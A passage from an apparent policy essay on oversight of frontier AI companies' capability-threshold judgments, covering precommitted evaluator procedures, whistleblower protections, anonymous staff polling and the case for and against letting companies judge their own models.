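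A company could also commit in advance to a procedure instead of a score. It might agree that seven evaluators will each write down the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and that stronger safeguards will apply if the median is above 20%. Because the evaluators could use whatever tests were current, the trigger would still work after a particular test became saturated. Before sharing her answer, each evaluator could publish a hash of a signed statement giving her probability and reasons, as Anthropic did with its descriptions of software flaws. Once the statements were released, anyone could confirm that she had not changed her answer after seeing the others.

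Even this leaves the company some control, because it decides what evidence to give the evaluators and may choose who they are. The threshold's wording would also have to stay the same until the evaluators had answered.

### Protection for staff who disagree

Employees have much of the evidence that outsiders lack. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under the company's exit documents if they refused to promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public about risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) also called for much stronger whistleblower protection, to give the public more confidence that companies were following their policies.

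California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. Developers can't punish these employees for reporting a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Employees can report to state or federal authorities, or to a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how they are handling the report.

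Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to give whistleblower protection to AI workers nationwide, including contractors, whom California's provisions leave out.

These laws are most useful to someone already convinced of a serious danger. They help an employee much less if she has one worrying test result and thinks there is a 43% chance the model has crossed the threshold. She may not know whether she has "reasonable cause", and whoever holds the next piece of evidence will probably not see her report. Someone with evidence that the model is safe has no reason to file a report, so even a company that read every report would get a biased sample of what its staff knew.

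An anonymous poll of all technical staff would collect both kinds of evidence, especially if it asked for probabilities and reasons. Embedded evaluators could run one, because they can speak to employees directly. Employees would need to know that the company could not see individual answers and that taking part did not break their confidentiality agreements.

### The case for company judgment

A company's staff usually know its models best because they see them during training, use them every day and remember how earlier versions failed. An outside expert with a few weeks' access may mistake an ordinary malfunction for a limit on the model's abilities, or give too much weight to one impressive result. METR, an outside evaluator, needed private information from Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

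Companies can also act sooner than outside reviewers. OpenAI announced restrictions on work with Astra the day after its staff concluded that they could not rule out a threshold crossing. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report nine weeks after receiving the private supplement. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

Publishing the evidence can be dangerous too. A detailed explanation of how a model helps with making a virus may help someone who wants to make one. Evidence about automated AI research can let a rival copy whatever made the company faster. METR, in the same post that called for whistleblower protection, accepts that transparency sometimes has to give way to security.

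These are good reasons to let a company make the first judgment and keep some evidence secret, but not to make it the only judge. A small outside team can examine dangerous material without publishing it, and the company can apply safeguards immediately while that team works. Insiders have the knowledge to judge well, but they also have salaries, shares and loyalty to colleagues that may affect their judgment, and secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice if this has happened.

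Reviewers who can see the evidence may still not reach an answer. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing it might have started a long argument, but it would also have let outsiders offer their own interpretations.
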